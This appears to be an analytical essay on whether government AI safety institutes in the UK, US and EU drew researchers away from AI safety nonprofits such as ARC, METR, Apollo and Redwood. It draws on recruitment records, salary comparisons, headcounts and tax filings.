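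Siddarth and Huang are harder to assess. They remained co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project while on secondment, so its headcount would not have changed. But a small group cannot easily replace two founders for a few months, and few people would leave a secure job to stand in for them, so organisations probably replace almost no one during a secondment. The organisation may therefore lose more work during a secondment than in the same months after a resignation, when it could recruit permanent replacements.

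DSIT still takes researchers on secondment. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists Jacob Pfau as a research scientist on a 24-month secondment, which the regulator approved in December 2025. He was presumably going to AISI, the part of DSIT that studies advanced AI, but the entry mentions neither AISI nor the employer that seconded him. He had been through an open competition, and the entry records another exception for him within the previous 12 months. Two years is long enough for an employer to need a replacement, even if it expects the person to return.

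Members of AISI's advisory board do not belong in the count, because serving on the board did not make them part of the government's research staff. The first board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist at the University of Montreal, and Paul Christiano, the co-founder of ARC, both of whom would have given up some time to serve.

### Ordinary staff and the bias in the record

The named recruits are mostly people the government wanted to announce. A minister gains more from publicising a Google DeepMind team leader or an Oxford professor than a junior engineer, so recruits from famous companies and universities are over-represented. Author lists on AISI's papers also over-represent researchers, who often have academic or AI safety backgrounds, relative to the software engineers who maintain the testing systems.

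The civil service register also includes less senior staff. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom DSIT reported as AISI appointments between April and October 2025. All had 24-month temporary contracts and none was on secondment. Seven had research or data science jobs, including Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems behave as intended, and the research engineers Arathi Mani, Tom Eccles and Keno Juchems. Four others were software engineers or managed them. The remaining four were the head of testing, a technical engagement lead, a technical programme manager and the chief information security officer.

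The register doesn't list previous employers, so these 15 people cannot change the percentages. But a third of those listed were in jobs such as software engineer or security officer, which people can often move into from an ordinary technology company without having worked on AI safety. The announcements of 2023 and 2024 featured nobody in such a role. The added-talent view would be strongest for these staff.

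The register covers only the better-paid recruits. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* explains that the Commission publishes appointments only if the salary is at or above the minimum for Pay Band 2, a senior civil service grade. Research engineers are listed because they earn that much, even though they may manage nobody. Staff who earn less remain hard to trace. When someone asked for the name, job title and grade of everyone appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024, DSIT's *Response* (2024) gave only part of this information.

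These gaps could hide evidence for either view. The less visible staff may include engineers from banks and software firms, whom no nonprofit would have hired. They may also include young researchers who had just finished a fellowship or a first job at a safety group. Safety groups would rarely have issued a press release when these researchers left.

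## Where the US institute and the EU AI Office found their staff

The US institute hired far fewer people than AISI, but its best-known recruit, Paul Christiano, is the clearest documented case of a government institute taking someone from a nonprofit. He founded ARC and was leading its research in the year before he became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Much less is known about his colleagues, and nobody appears to have compiled where EU AI Office staff worked before.

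### Paul Christiano's move from ARC

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which stayed very small. According to its job advert *ARC is hiring!*, its research staff in early 2022 consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. By the summer of 2023, Jacob Hilton and up to three temporary researchers had joined them on the theory team, according to a later advert, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*.

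He could stay at ARC while serving on the British taskforce's advisory board that year, but the American job was a much larger commitment. Axios reported his appointment on 16 April 2024. The Commerce Department announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* that he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

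METR had announced its separation from ARC by December 2023, four months before Christiano took the job, so METR did not lose an employee when he was appointed. He had been a technical adviser and board member there, and METR's *Paul Christiano* now describes him as no longer affiliated, without giving a date or reason for his departure.

### What ARC lost

ARC lost its founder, who was also one of its three permanent theorists. Hilton took over as executive director, the title given in *Jacob Hilton*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The change left a small team with one researcher fewer and gave Hilton more to manage.

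ARC also could not easily recruit a replacement, because it had paused hiring in January 2024 and did not plan to process applications until the second half of the year. The pause began three months before the government announced Christiano's appointment, so it may have been unrelated to his departure, though he could already have known in January that he was likely to leave.

The Alignment Research Center has since grown and now lists five full-time researchers: Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Mike Winer and Christiano, who has returned. Three of the five are new. The list no longer includes Xu and gives no information about where he went.

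Whether those three count as backfill depends on what they did before, which the staff list omits. In 2023, ARC advertised for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, including those who had never worked on AI alignment. ARC may have replaced its losses with such newcomers to the field, or it may have hired from other safety groups and left them with vacancies.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued its research without Christiano as a full-time member. Eric wrote in *ARC progress update* that in 2025 the group was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since his internship there in 2022. He attributed most of this to a narrower goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random samples. As an ARC researcher, he has reasons to describe the group's work favourably, and he could not know how much faster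 it would have gone with Christiano there. Christiano also still made some contributions, and one ARC post credits him with joint work that came out before his return.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton became vice-president of research. ARC had gone more than two years without its founder working full-time. On his website, Christiano describes himself as a former technical lead of the US institute and CAISI, and now a technical adviser. He works for CAISI one day a week.

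In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he would also be a director of the company, but the foundation announced him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Because of the appointment, he takes no part in CAISI's model evaluations or its work on OpenAI. Testing models was the main job the government gave him in 2024, so he now does very little of the work CAISI recruited him for.

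Christiano worked on AI safety before, during and after his time in government, so hiring him almost certainly moved a researcher within the field rather than adding one. ARC does mathematical theory and the government wanted tests, so he also moved from theory, which has few specialists, to evaluation.

This one case doesn't show how often such moves happened. Christiano was among the most prominent people in the field, and the government offered him a senior position with influence over a new institution. A junior engineer at METR would have received a different offer and might have weighed it differently. ARC is also unusual because its researchers need strong mathematics more than experience with AI models, which probably makes them easier to replace than staff at a group that builds tests. The move does show that a nonprofit could survive losing its leader to government for two years.

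### The other leaders

The Commerce Department named four other leaders alongside Christiano. They joined director Elizabeth Kelly and chief technology officer Elham Tabassi, whom the department had announced in February. The table also includes the two people the department chose to run CAISI in April 2026.

| Name | Announced or chosen | Previous employer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2024 | ARC | Head of AI safety |
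| Mara Quintero Campbell | April 2024 | Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff |
| Adam Russell | April 2024 | University of Southern California | Chief vision officer |
| Rob Reich | April 2024 | Stanford University | Senior adviser |
| Mark Latonero | April 2024 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Head of international engagement |
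| Collin Burns | April 2026 | Anthropic | Director, for a few days |
| Chris Fall | April 2026 | MITRE | Director until July 2026 |

Of the five people announced in April 2024, two came from government, two from universities and one from a nonprofit. Christiano, who came from the nonprofit, was the only one whose previous group worked mainly on AI safety. Reich was on public service leave from Stanford, so Stanford could expect him back. Russell still directed an AI division at his university when the department announced his new role, and he may have kept the university post.

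Fall's case shows the risk of counting nonprofits by legal status. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that he had spent nearly four years as a vice-president of MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. Counting him as a nonprofit hire would raise the table's nonprofit share to two in seven, but he did not come from a group like METR or Redwood.

Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, lost his appointment almost at once. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that it had decided to go in a different direction. If Burns left Anthropic for this job, the company lost a researcher without the government gaining one. The episode may also have made other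 company researchers more reluctant to apply, which would leave CAISI more dependent on universities, nonprofits and the rest of government.

### The size and background of the technical staff

CAISI does not appear to have published a count of its technical staff, for 2024 or for now. McAleese's count lists no technical staff there, but it must be incomplete, because NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams of software engineers, research scientists, cybersecurity and biology specialists, and experienced measurement scientists.

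CAISI's budget allows a rough estimate of how many staff it can employ. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and about half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then another 18% for contracts and computing.

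At those rates, $15 million would pay for about 33 people, and the appropriation alone would pay for about 22. IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support worker, so CAISI would have roughly 19 to 30 technical staff. The true number could be higher if many employees are junior or some are on loan from other agencies, and lower if CAISI spends more on computing than IFP assumes. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, at least three times this estimate.

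A team of that size could still have hurt the nonprofits. If half its technical staff had come from them, they would have lost about 10 to 15 people, at least as many as worked at Redwood Research by McAleese's count. Except in Christiano's case, the public record contains little more than general impressions of where these employees came from.

*On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the most specific impression of the institute's staff. It describes them as mostly people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, rather than specialists in bias and misinformation. People with that concern are more likely than other engineers to have worked at a safety nonprofit, or to have considered it. But the essay gives no numbers or previous employers, and people with that concern could also have come from other kinds of organizations.

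CAISI requires its staff to be American citizens, so it cannot hire the foreign researchers who work at Berkeley's safety groups. In a 2023 job advert, ARC offered to sponsor visas and said it was exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main American work visas for skilled professionals. A nonprofit in that position could replace an American who left for government with someone from abroad.

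Location would have made changing jobs easier. CAISI expects staff to work in person, but it has an office in downtown San Francisco as well as one in Washington, so an evaluator in Berkeley could join without relocating.

The agency was not competing for staff this autumn, at least through advertised jobs. When NIST updated the careers page on 30 September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring, although one accepted researchers through a fellowship programme run with the National Academies. That could change quickly, because the president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, which would pay for nearly 60 people at IFP's rates.

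### The cuts of 2025

Specialists dismissed by a government may return to the groups they left, or they may leave the field. In February 2025, many of the US institute's staff were at risk of dismissal. The Trump administration was encouraging agencies to consider dismissing recently hired employees, who are easier to dismiss during their probationary period. Axios (2025) noted that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute itself was new.

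On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary employees at NIST were expecting dismissal, and described the institute as "gutted". The same day Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported plans to dismiss up to about 500 people. Some employees had received verbal notice, but some of Bloomberg's sources said that officials had not settled the final number. Lawfare later said President Trump had announced that he would dismiss 497 people. "Announced" is too strong, because the exact figure came from unnamed sources and the early reports describe preparations.

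In the first round, on 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary NIST employees, about 15% of the 497 in the plan. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that manage federal support for semiconductor manufacturing under the CHIPS Act, and that the dismissals included no technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals but says the 42 had been hired under provisions of that act, which also let NIST recruit experts in other critical technologies, so some of them could have worked elsewhere in the agency.

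Neither report says how many of the 73 worked at the AI institute. If Axios is right about technical staff, the institute's evaluators kept their jobs in this round, and the predicted gutting did not happen that month. Some may have resigned anyway, since two weeks of expecting dismissal gave them a strong reason to accept another offer. METR and other groups could have benefited, but there is no public count of such resignations.

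Later departures are almost as poorly documented. ABC News says that CAISI has lost staff but does not say how many or where they went. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Fall's resignation in July 2026, after which Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House in October would have made up about a tenth of a staff of 33. According to Reuters, they would have reported to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, so they would have stayed in government rather than returning to the nonprofits.

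### The EU AI Office and other institutes

There appear to be no public data on where the EU AI Office's staff worked before. McAleese classed all its AI safety staff as non-technical, but this is weak evidence because he classed CAISI's staff the same way. If he was right about the office, it would have hired mainly from policy groups, universities and other parts of the European Commission, and METR and Apollo would have lost few staff to it.

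The Commission's employment rules generally require staff to be citizens of an EU country, which excludes most Americans and, since Brexit, most British people. The AI Office could still have hired Europeans working in London or Berkeley, or graduates who would otherwise have gone there. It has also contracted out some evaluation work, including to METR, which may have reduced the number of evaluators it had to employ.

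This evidence isn't enough to estimate how many of the office's recruits would otherwise have worked on AI safety elsewhere. The share could be low if most were Commission lawyers and officials new to the subject, or high if the office recruited heavily from policy groups already working on advanced AI. No breakdown of staff by previous employer seems to exist for Japan's institute or those in other countries either.

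## What the recruits would have done without a government post

Several people who joined AISI have explained why they chose it, but hardly any have said which job they would otherwise have taken. Most were recruiting for AISI at the time, so they had little reason to say much about what other employers offered. Their explanations still help narrow down the alternatives.

A reason to prefer government to an AI company may not be a reason to prefer it to a nonprofit. For example, METR refuses money from AI companies, so a researcher who wanted to escape commercial pressure could have gone there. The view that the institutes added talent to the field is right only if they hired people who wanted something that METR, Apollo or Redwood could not give them.

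### What government could offer

Influence on policy comes closest to such a reason. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI for the government. She told Perrigo, for a TIME profile, that decisions about governing AI should come from a "public interest body that is genuinely representing people". No nonprofit, however independent, can claim to be such a body.

Government staff also take part in negotiations. In his first few days at AISI, Geoffrey Irving advised on the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. A mid-2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers direct contact with the Prime Minister's office.

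Nonprofits have some influence on policy too. According to METR's August 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, governments use its measurements of AI progress to inform national policy. METR also helped propose the safety policies that most large AI developers have since adopted. A researcher could therefore have worked at METR to give governments better evidence, but not to help write a government's position.

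Access to unreleased models is a weaker reason. AISI offers its researchers early access to models from several companies, and The New York Times reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model. But METR has also tested unreleased models, and in some evaluations it has used internal information about how a company trained its model. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive that kind of information.

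TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the British government asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and dropped the request when the companies objected. Anyone who cared most about deep access to models would probably have chosen a company over both AISI and METR.

Independence from companies doesn't distinguish AISI from the nonprofits either. Joseph Bloom, who leads AISI's Model Transparency team, argues that its staff have good incentives because they cannot have significant conflicts of interest. That helps to explain why someone would leave OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not why they would choose AISI over METR.

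AISI's London base must have mattered to some recruits. METR expects its technical staff to spend three to five days a week in its Berkeley office, which rules it out for many people with a partner, children or a house in Britain. In 2023, someone settled in London who wanted to evaluate models outside a company had few options besides Apollo. AISI's location therefore probably helped it hire people METR could not have, and made it compete more directly with Apollo for staff.

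### Geoffrey Irving's two accounts

Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined AISI. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI the following April. He has explained that move twice, first in his early months at AISI and again as he prepared to leave.

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined mainly because he thought technical safety research was progressing too slowly and too few people, especially senior researchers, were doing technical work close to policy. He also expected to achieve more at AISI than in a company's safety team. Safety work at companies had made him uneasy because it sped up AI progress as well as making AI safer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI. He compares AISI with companies throughout the essay and does not mention considering a nonprofit.

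In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving says he had thought of the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. Most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside an AI company, where he would have deeper access to models and could work at a larger scale. He now calls that "a bad take", partly blames his "AI lab blinders" for it, and says independent research has far more scope than he had realised. He also thinks company safety teams pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

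He therefore probably would not have joined a nonprofit in 2024. A researcher who believed that safety work belonged in companies had little reason to leave Google DeepMind for a small group with less computing power. Without AISI, he would most likely have stayed there or moved to another developer. His move still counts as a relocation, but not as a loss to a nonprofit.

Some doubt remains. He had a low opinion of independent groups' research, but he wanted his next job to give him influence on policy, which some nonprofits could have offered. His unease about company work might have led him to leave even without AISI. He was also recalling views from two years earlier just as he was about to start his own nonprofit, which may have led him to exaggerate how much his mind had changed.

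If groupthink was as common in company safety teams as Irving suggests, many of his colleagues probably shared his old view of independent research and, like him, would have seen a nonprofit as a distant second choice. This partly supports the added-talent view for senior company researchers. The nonprofits lost few of these people, but most of them already worked on AI safety.

### Recruits from other backgrounds

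Bloom came from the kind of small independent group that the crowding-out view is about. In his online profile, *Joseph Bloom*, he says he co-founded Decode Research, which built research infrastructure for AI safety, and worked independently on how neural networks operate internally. He does not give Decode's legal form. He was already committed to the field, so he would almost certainly have kept working on AI safety without AISI, at Decode or somewhere similar.

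When Bloom recommends AISI to others, he emphasises its relationships with companies, ministers and researchers. If governments come to take AI seriously, he expects Britain to have considerable influence over how they regulate it. If they do not, he thinks AISI can still push companies to improve by showing where their safeguards fail. He also praises METR's review of a sabotage report and says AISI's work can play a similar role. He evidently regards some of the two organisations' work as interchangeable, as one would expect if they were competing for the same staff.

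Xander Davies, the red-team leader, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times. If that job had nothing to do with safety, his decision added a person to the AI safety field. Without a government post in 2023, Nitarshan Rajkumar would most likely have continued the doctorate he had paused. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he left the civil service in August 2024.

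The answer is clearer for career civil servants, who move from one government priority to the next and would probably have gone to another ministry or taskforce without AISI. Nate Burnikell, now AISI's chief strategy officer, worked on Britain's responses to Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. He later led AISI's research and evaluation teams. The government page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists similar work for Ollie Ilott, the founding director, on Brexit and the Covid-19 taskforce.

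Adam Beaumont, AISI's former interim director, had held government posts since 2007. He told Transformer (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*) that he wanted to help make AISI "a lasting authority on AI security". Nothing in his career suggests that he would otherwise have applied to an AI safety nonprofit.

AISI could hire such people with almost no loss to the nonprofits. But they mostly supply management, security expertise and knowledge of government, so they are weak evidence of what its researchers and engineers would have done otherwise.

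### How the salaries compare

Pay gives a rough idea of what the recruits gave up. The AI Security Institute's mid-2026 advert lists five salary levels for technical staff, from £65,000 to £145,000. Senior leaders can earn more. *Chief Research Officer*, another of the institute's 2026 adverts, lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for the person who will run the institute alongside the director.

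METR pays much more. METR (2026) says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies. Besides its August advert for people to run evaluations, it has advertised for an engineer to manage its cloud computing.

Apollo Research is the closest comparison in London. Its advert for a *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* offers £100,000 to £200,000 plus equity, and its expired advert for a *Research Scientist / Engineer* gives the same range. But Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission, so its current pay is no longer that of a nonprofit. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also listed a London post in September 2026 for research on supervising more capable AI systems, but did not make clear whether the employer was a nonprofit.

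The table converts these salaries at $1.345 to the pound, the rate implied by a conversion in The New York Times in May 2026.

| Employer | Job | Advertised salary | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Researchers and engineers, all levels | £65,000–145,000 | $87,000–195,000 |
| AISI | Usual level for Bloom's team | £85,000–95,000 | $114,000–128,000 |
| AISI | Chief research officer | £230,000–240,000 | $309,000–323,000 |
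| METR | Running evaluations | $286,000–503,000 | £213,000–374,000 |
| METR | Cloud engineer | $285,548–428,581 | £212,000–319,000 |
| Apollo | Backend software engineer | £100,000–200,000 | $135,000–269,000 |
| London employer, legal form unclear | Founding researcher or engineer | £100,000–290,000 | $135,000–390,000 |

METR's lowest salary for running evaluations is 47% above AISI's normal maximum and more than twice what a new member of Bloom's team would usually earn. Even the salary for AISI's chief research officer would be near the bottom of METR's range. Higher living costs in the San Francisco Bay Area offset part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

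The AISI salaries already include a technical allowance. At the usual level for Bloom's team, the base salary is £44,195 and the allowance adds £40,805 to £50,805. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £12,800 a year at this level. METR matches its employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary.

Some British groups pay about as much as AISI. In June 2026 Musyimi of Impact Ops, which recruits for AI safety organisations, listed a job in Cambridge at £80,000 to £100,000. Musyimi also listed research posts at $100,000 to $250,000 (£74,000 to £186,000), with visa sponsorship for London or Berkeley. A researcher choosing between those employers and AISI might have given up little or no pay.

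All these figures date from 2026, after most of AISI's staff had joined. METR's pay may also have risen recently. In March, METR advertised a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job at $250,000 to $450,000. Both ends of that range are lower than in its August advert, although the two adverts are for different jobs. METR has had trouble hiring even at these salaries.

### What a pay cut reveals

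Suppose a researcher has salary offers of $1 million from an AI company, $300,000 from METR and $121,000 from AISI, and accepts AISI's. The researcher must value the other attractions of the AISI job at least $179,000 a year more than those of the METR job. But the choice does not show what the researcher would have done if AISI had never existed. They might have joined METR, or they might have accepted the AI company's offer.

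Many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages, which makes it more plausible that their second choice was a nonprofit. Anyone willing to take so large a cut could also have afforded to work at METR, where the cut would have been smaller. Supporters of the added-talent view can, however, cite the same pay cuts as evidence that AISI drew people away from industry.

A published salary also shows what a recruit gave up only if that recruit could have had the job. An engineer in London whom METR had rejected would not have given up $286,000 a year by joining AISI for £90,000. Any loss of pay may also be temporary. Many AISI contracts last two years, and Bloom accepts that some junior staff may hope to work at an AI company later. For them, a modestly paid job at AISI could lead to a better-paid one.

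After joining AISI, Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he described to The New York Times as "expensive". The company's value has since risen more than two-hundredfold, by the newspaper's figures. As an investor, though, he had no obvious reason to be choosing between AISI and a research job at a nonprofit.

### The case that institutes and nonprofits competed directly

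People who hold the crowding-out view put more weight on what recruits already believed. In 2023, someone who was worried about advanced AI and did not want to work for an AI company had only a handful of employers to choose from, each with a few vacancies. They would probably have applied to METR, Apollo or Redwood whether or not a government institute existed. The chance to influence ministers might explain why they chose AISI, but the group that would otherwise have hired them would still have lost a recruit.

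AISI recruits in the same places as nonprofit evaluation and research groups. The 80,000 Hours job board, used by people who want to reduce the risks from AI, has listed AISI vacancies on its page *UK Government, AI Security Institute*. When hiring research scientists for Bloom's team, AISI counts training in technical AI safety at MATS or a similar programme as an advantage.

The jobs are also alike. Bloom's team wants researchers to measure how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and to find out whether models behave differently when they detect a test. METR was hiring researchers this year to study how well models can evade monitoring, and whether a model capable of causing a catastrophe would be likely to cause one. One person could easily have been qualified for both jobs. Nationality would rarely have determined which one they could take, because METR can usually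 sponsor American visas and AISI can hire people from most countries.

Other employers also hire people from outside AI safety. METR wanted its cloud engineer to have at least eight years' professional experience, but it listed familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus. Some of the software engineers who entered the field through AISI could therefore have entered it through METR. They would have had to hear about METR and be willing to live in Berkeley, and METR would have needed the money and vacancies to hire them.

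Nonprofits had few posts and turned away most applicants, so the crowding-out view is weakest in assuming that people who wanted to work on AI safety would have found another job in it. A recruit who would have applied to these groups and received no offers was an addition to the field, however strongly they cared about AI risk. How many recruits fit this description depends largely on how experienced they were.

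### Junior and senior candidates

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the staff that AI safety organisations needed. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers entering the field, but a shortage of senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so an organisation with money for new staff may still be unable to take them on.

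Organisations respond by becoming extremely selective. They look for people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Some interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently.

The report summarises impressions and does not count applicants or vacancies. MATS Research runs one of the main training programmes for new researchers, so it has an interest in the subject. But it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is for its graduates to find jobs, which makes that finding more credible.

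This suggests that other candidates fill most of the junior posts left open by government hiring. If AISI hires a recent graduate who would otherwise have gone to Apollo, Apollo can offer the place to another candidate, who may get a first job in the field as a result. When a junior researcher leaves, their supervisor also has time to supervise a replacement. Some large organisations told MATS Research that internal headcount limits were holding back their growth, and an employer in that position has good reason to refill a vacancy quickly.

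Even with a long queue of applicants, a group that accepts only people who can already work alone may reject them all or wait months for the right candidate. Groups probably replace most of the juniors they lose within a year or two, but far fewer in the first few months.

Senior researchers are much harder to replace. Few people can choose a research direction and lead a team, and most of them already have good jobs. A group that recruits one will often hire from another AI safety employer, starting a vacancy chain. Suppose newcomers eventually fill 90% of the gaps left by junior staff and 20% of those left by senior staff. For every ten people who moved, one post somewhere in the field would stay empty if they were junior, and eight if they were senior. Nobody has measured these rates, but the difference is probably large.

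A group that loses a senior researcher can also lose junior posts. If the researcher supervised three juniors and nobody can take over, the group may end up with four fewer people. AISI can ask the same researcher to supervise three juniors in London, so the field may keep the junior places that the nonprofit loses. A senior recruit from outside AI safety adds more than their own work to the field, because they can also supervise juniors whom nobody could previously have supervised.

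The AI Security Institute has continued to look for senior people. It listed eight openings in October 2026. Four were invitations to register interest, including one for research directors, and three of the others were for an engineering lead, a workstream lead and a senior software engineer. Irving ended his account of his time at the institute by encouraging experienced research leaders to apply for his job.

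AI may widen the gap between junior and senior staff. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers got much better results from AI tools than beginners, who often accepted poorly designed code. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. A nonprofit that loses a junior engineer may then give the work to AI agents supervised by a senior colleague. That would lower the backfill rate without necessarily reducing how much research the group could do.

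## How the nonprofits fared, and the pull of AI companies

If the institutes took many people from the nonprofits, the nonprofits should show lower headcounts, slower growth or posts that stayed open. METR and the Center for AI Safety have grown since 2022, while Redwood Research shrank sharply. But AI companies were recruiting from the same groups throughout, and the best-documented departures were to Anthropic rather than to a government.

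### Headcounts since 2022

None of these groups seems to publish its headcount for every year. The figures below come from tax filings, a news report and McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which supplies the whole 2025 column.

| Organisation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | part of ARC | no figure | 21–31 (estimate from payroll) | 31 | about 35 |
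| Apollo Research | did not exist | no figure | no figure | 19 | no figure |
| Redwood Research | 38, including a shared office | no figure | about 3 on the payroll | 10 | no figure |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | no figure | no figure | 10 | no figure |

American charities report on their tax forms everyone they employed at any time in the year, even for a month, while McAleese estimated full-time equivalents. A difference of a few people between two columns may therefore not reflect a real difference in staffing.

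The 2024 figure for METR is an estimate. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a digest of METR's tax filing, names 11 people who received about half of METR's $4.1 million payroll that year. If everyone else earned between $100,000 and $200,000, METR paid another 10 to 20 people. It had about 35 staff by August 2026. In late November it listed 32 or 33 technical and operations staff, depending on the version of the page, plus leaders and policy staff. The total was probably above 35, so METR seems to have grown a little since August.

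The Center for AI Safety began in 2022 with five employees and spent $0.8 million that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists a 2024 budget of $7.2 million, about nine times as much. McAleese's figure of ten people looks low for that budget, and an undated directory entry, Built In's *Center for AI Safety*, gives 25. The center grew several times over even though at least one member of AISI's first research team had experience there.

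Apollo Research was still hiring for several posts and seeking funding when it published its *Apollo 18-Month Update* in December 2024. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, it announced a San Francisco office with three people and a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. Some of Apollo's recent hiring is commercial. It raised money from investors to build products, and it has advertised for product engineers as well as researchers. Its total headcount is therefore becoming a less reliable guide to how many people there test models in the public interest.

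Crowding out is still possible even though these groups grew, because a group can grow and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. METR grew by about 13% between September 2025 and August 2026. McAleese's curve for the technical field rises by 21% a year, and at that rate METR would have had 37 or 38 people instead of 35. A gap of two or three people is well within the error of these counts. The field's average is also a poor benchmark for METR, which wanted to grow much faster and had the money to do so.

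### Redwood's departures

Redwood is the only one of the four whose staff clearly fell. Intellispect, a site that summarises charity tax forms, lists 38 employees for it in 2022. Part of the later fall came from a reorganisation. In 2022 Redwood ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on similar problems. Constellation became a separate organisation in 2023, with 13 employees according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*. Even if all 13 had previously been on Redwood's payroll, Redwood would still have had 25 other employees in 2022.

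Redwood's salary bill fell by a third between 2022 and 2023, from $5.1 million to $3.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. In 2024 it was $0.7 million, almost exactly the combined pay of chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, chief executive Michael Shlegeris and Fabien Roger, a researcher who left in July. Redwood spent $2.9 million in total that year, and McAleese counted ten technical staff there in 2025. It may have paid other researchers as contractors or through another organisation, so its staff probably shrank less than its payroll.

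A drop in donations could also explain why Redwood did not replace everyone who left, even if good candidates were available. It received $9.4 million in donations in 2023 and less than $10,000 in 2024, when it relied on its reserves.

The filings give leaving dates for five technical staff. Daniel Ziegler and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill left in June 2023, Evgenia Nitishinskaya in July, Kshitij Sachan in November and Roger the following summer. Ziegler, Sachan and Roger all appear on a 2026 list of Anthropic researchers by Beth Barnes, METR's founder. The filings do not give the next employers of the other two. The dates alone might suggest moves to AISI, because Ian Hogarth took charge of its forerunner in June 2023 and began recruiting.

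Tao Lin, who is also on Barnes's list, was on Redwood's technical staff in 2022 and METR's in 2024. If he went straight from METR to Anthropic, METR lost someone it had recruited from the small group of safety nonprofits. METR might have had a post to refill because Anthropic hired him, and Redwood because METR did. A vacancy chain like this makes the original cause of a shortage hard to find.

Other researchers also moved between nonprofits. Josh Clymer had been a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, according to his METR staff profile, and Lawrence Chan worked at Redwood and ARC before METR. These groups were competing with one another for staff both before and after governments began competing too.

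AISI probably recruited someone from this circle too, since its first progress report listed Redwood and the Center for AI Safety among its researchers' backgrounds. But no public source appears to name anyone who resigned from METR, Apollo, Redwood or the Center for AI Safety and went straight to an institute. Paul Christiano's departure from ARC remains the best-known case. Without names from the other four groups, outsiders cannot tell who replaced anyone who left them for an institute. Redwood was recruiting technical and operations staff in 2026, but its advert does not distinguish replacements from new posts.

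### The hiring shortages at METR and AISI

METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 in August 2026 and still could not find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but was limited by the supply of talent. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage restricted how many questions METR could study, especially about the internal reasoning of AI models. He said he would be happy to see ten times as many people in the field.

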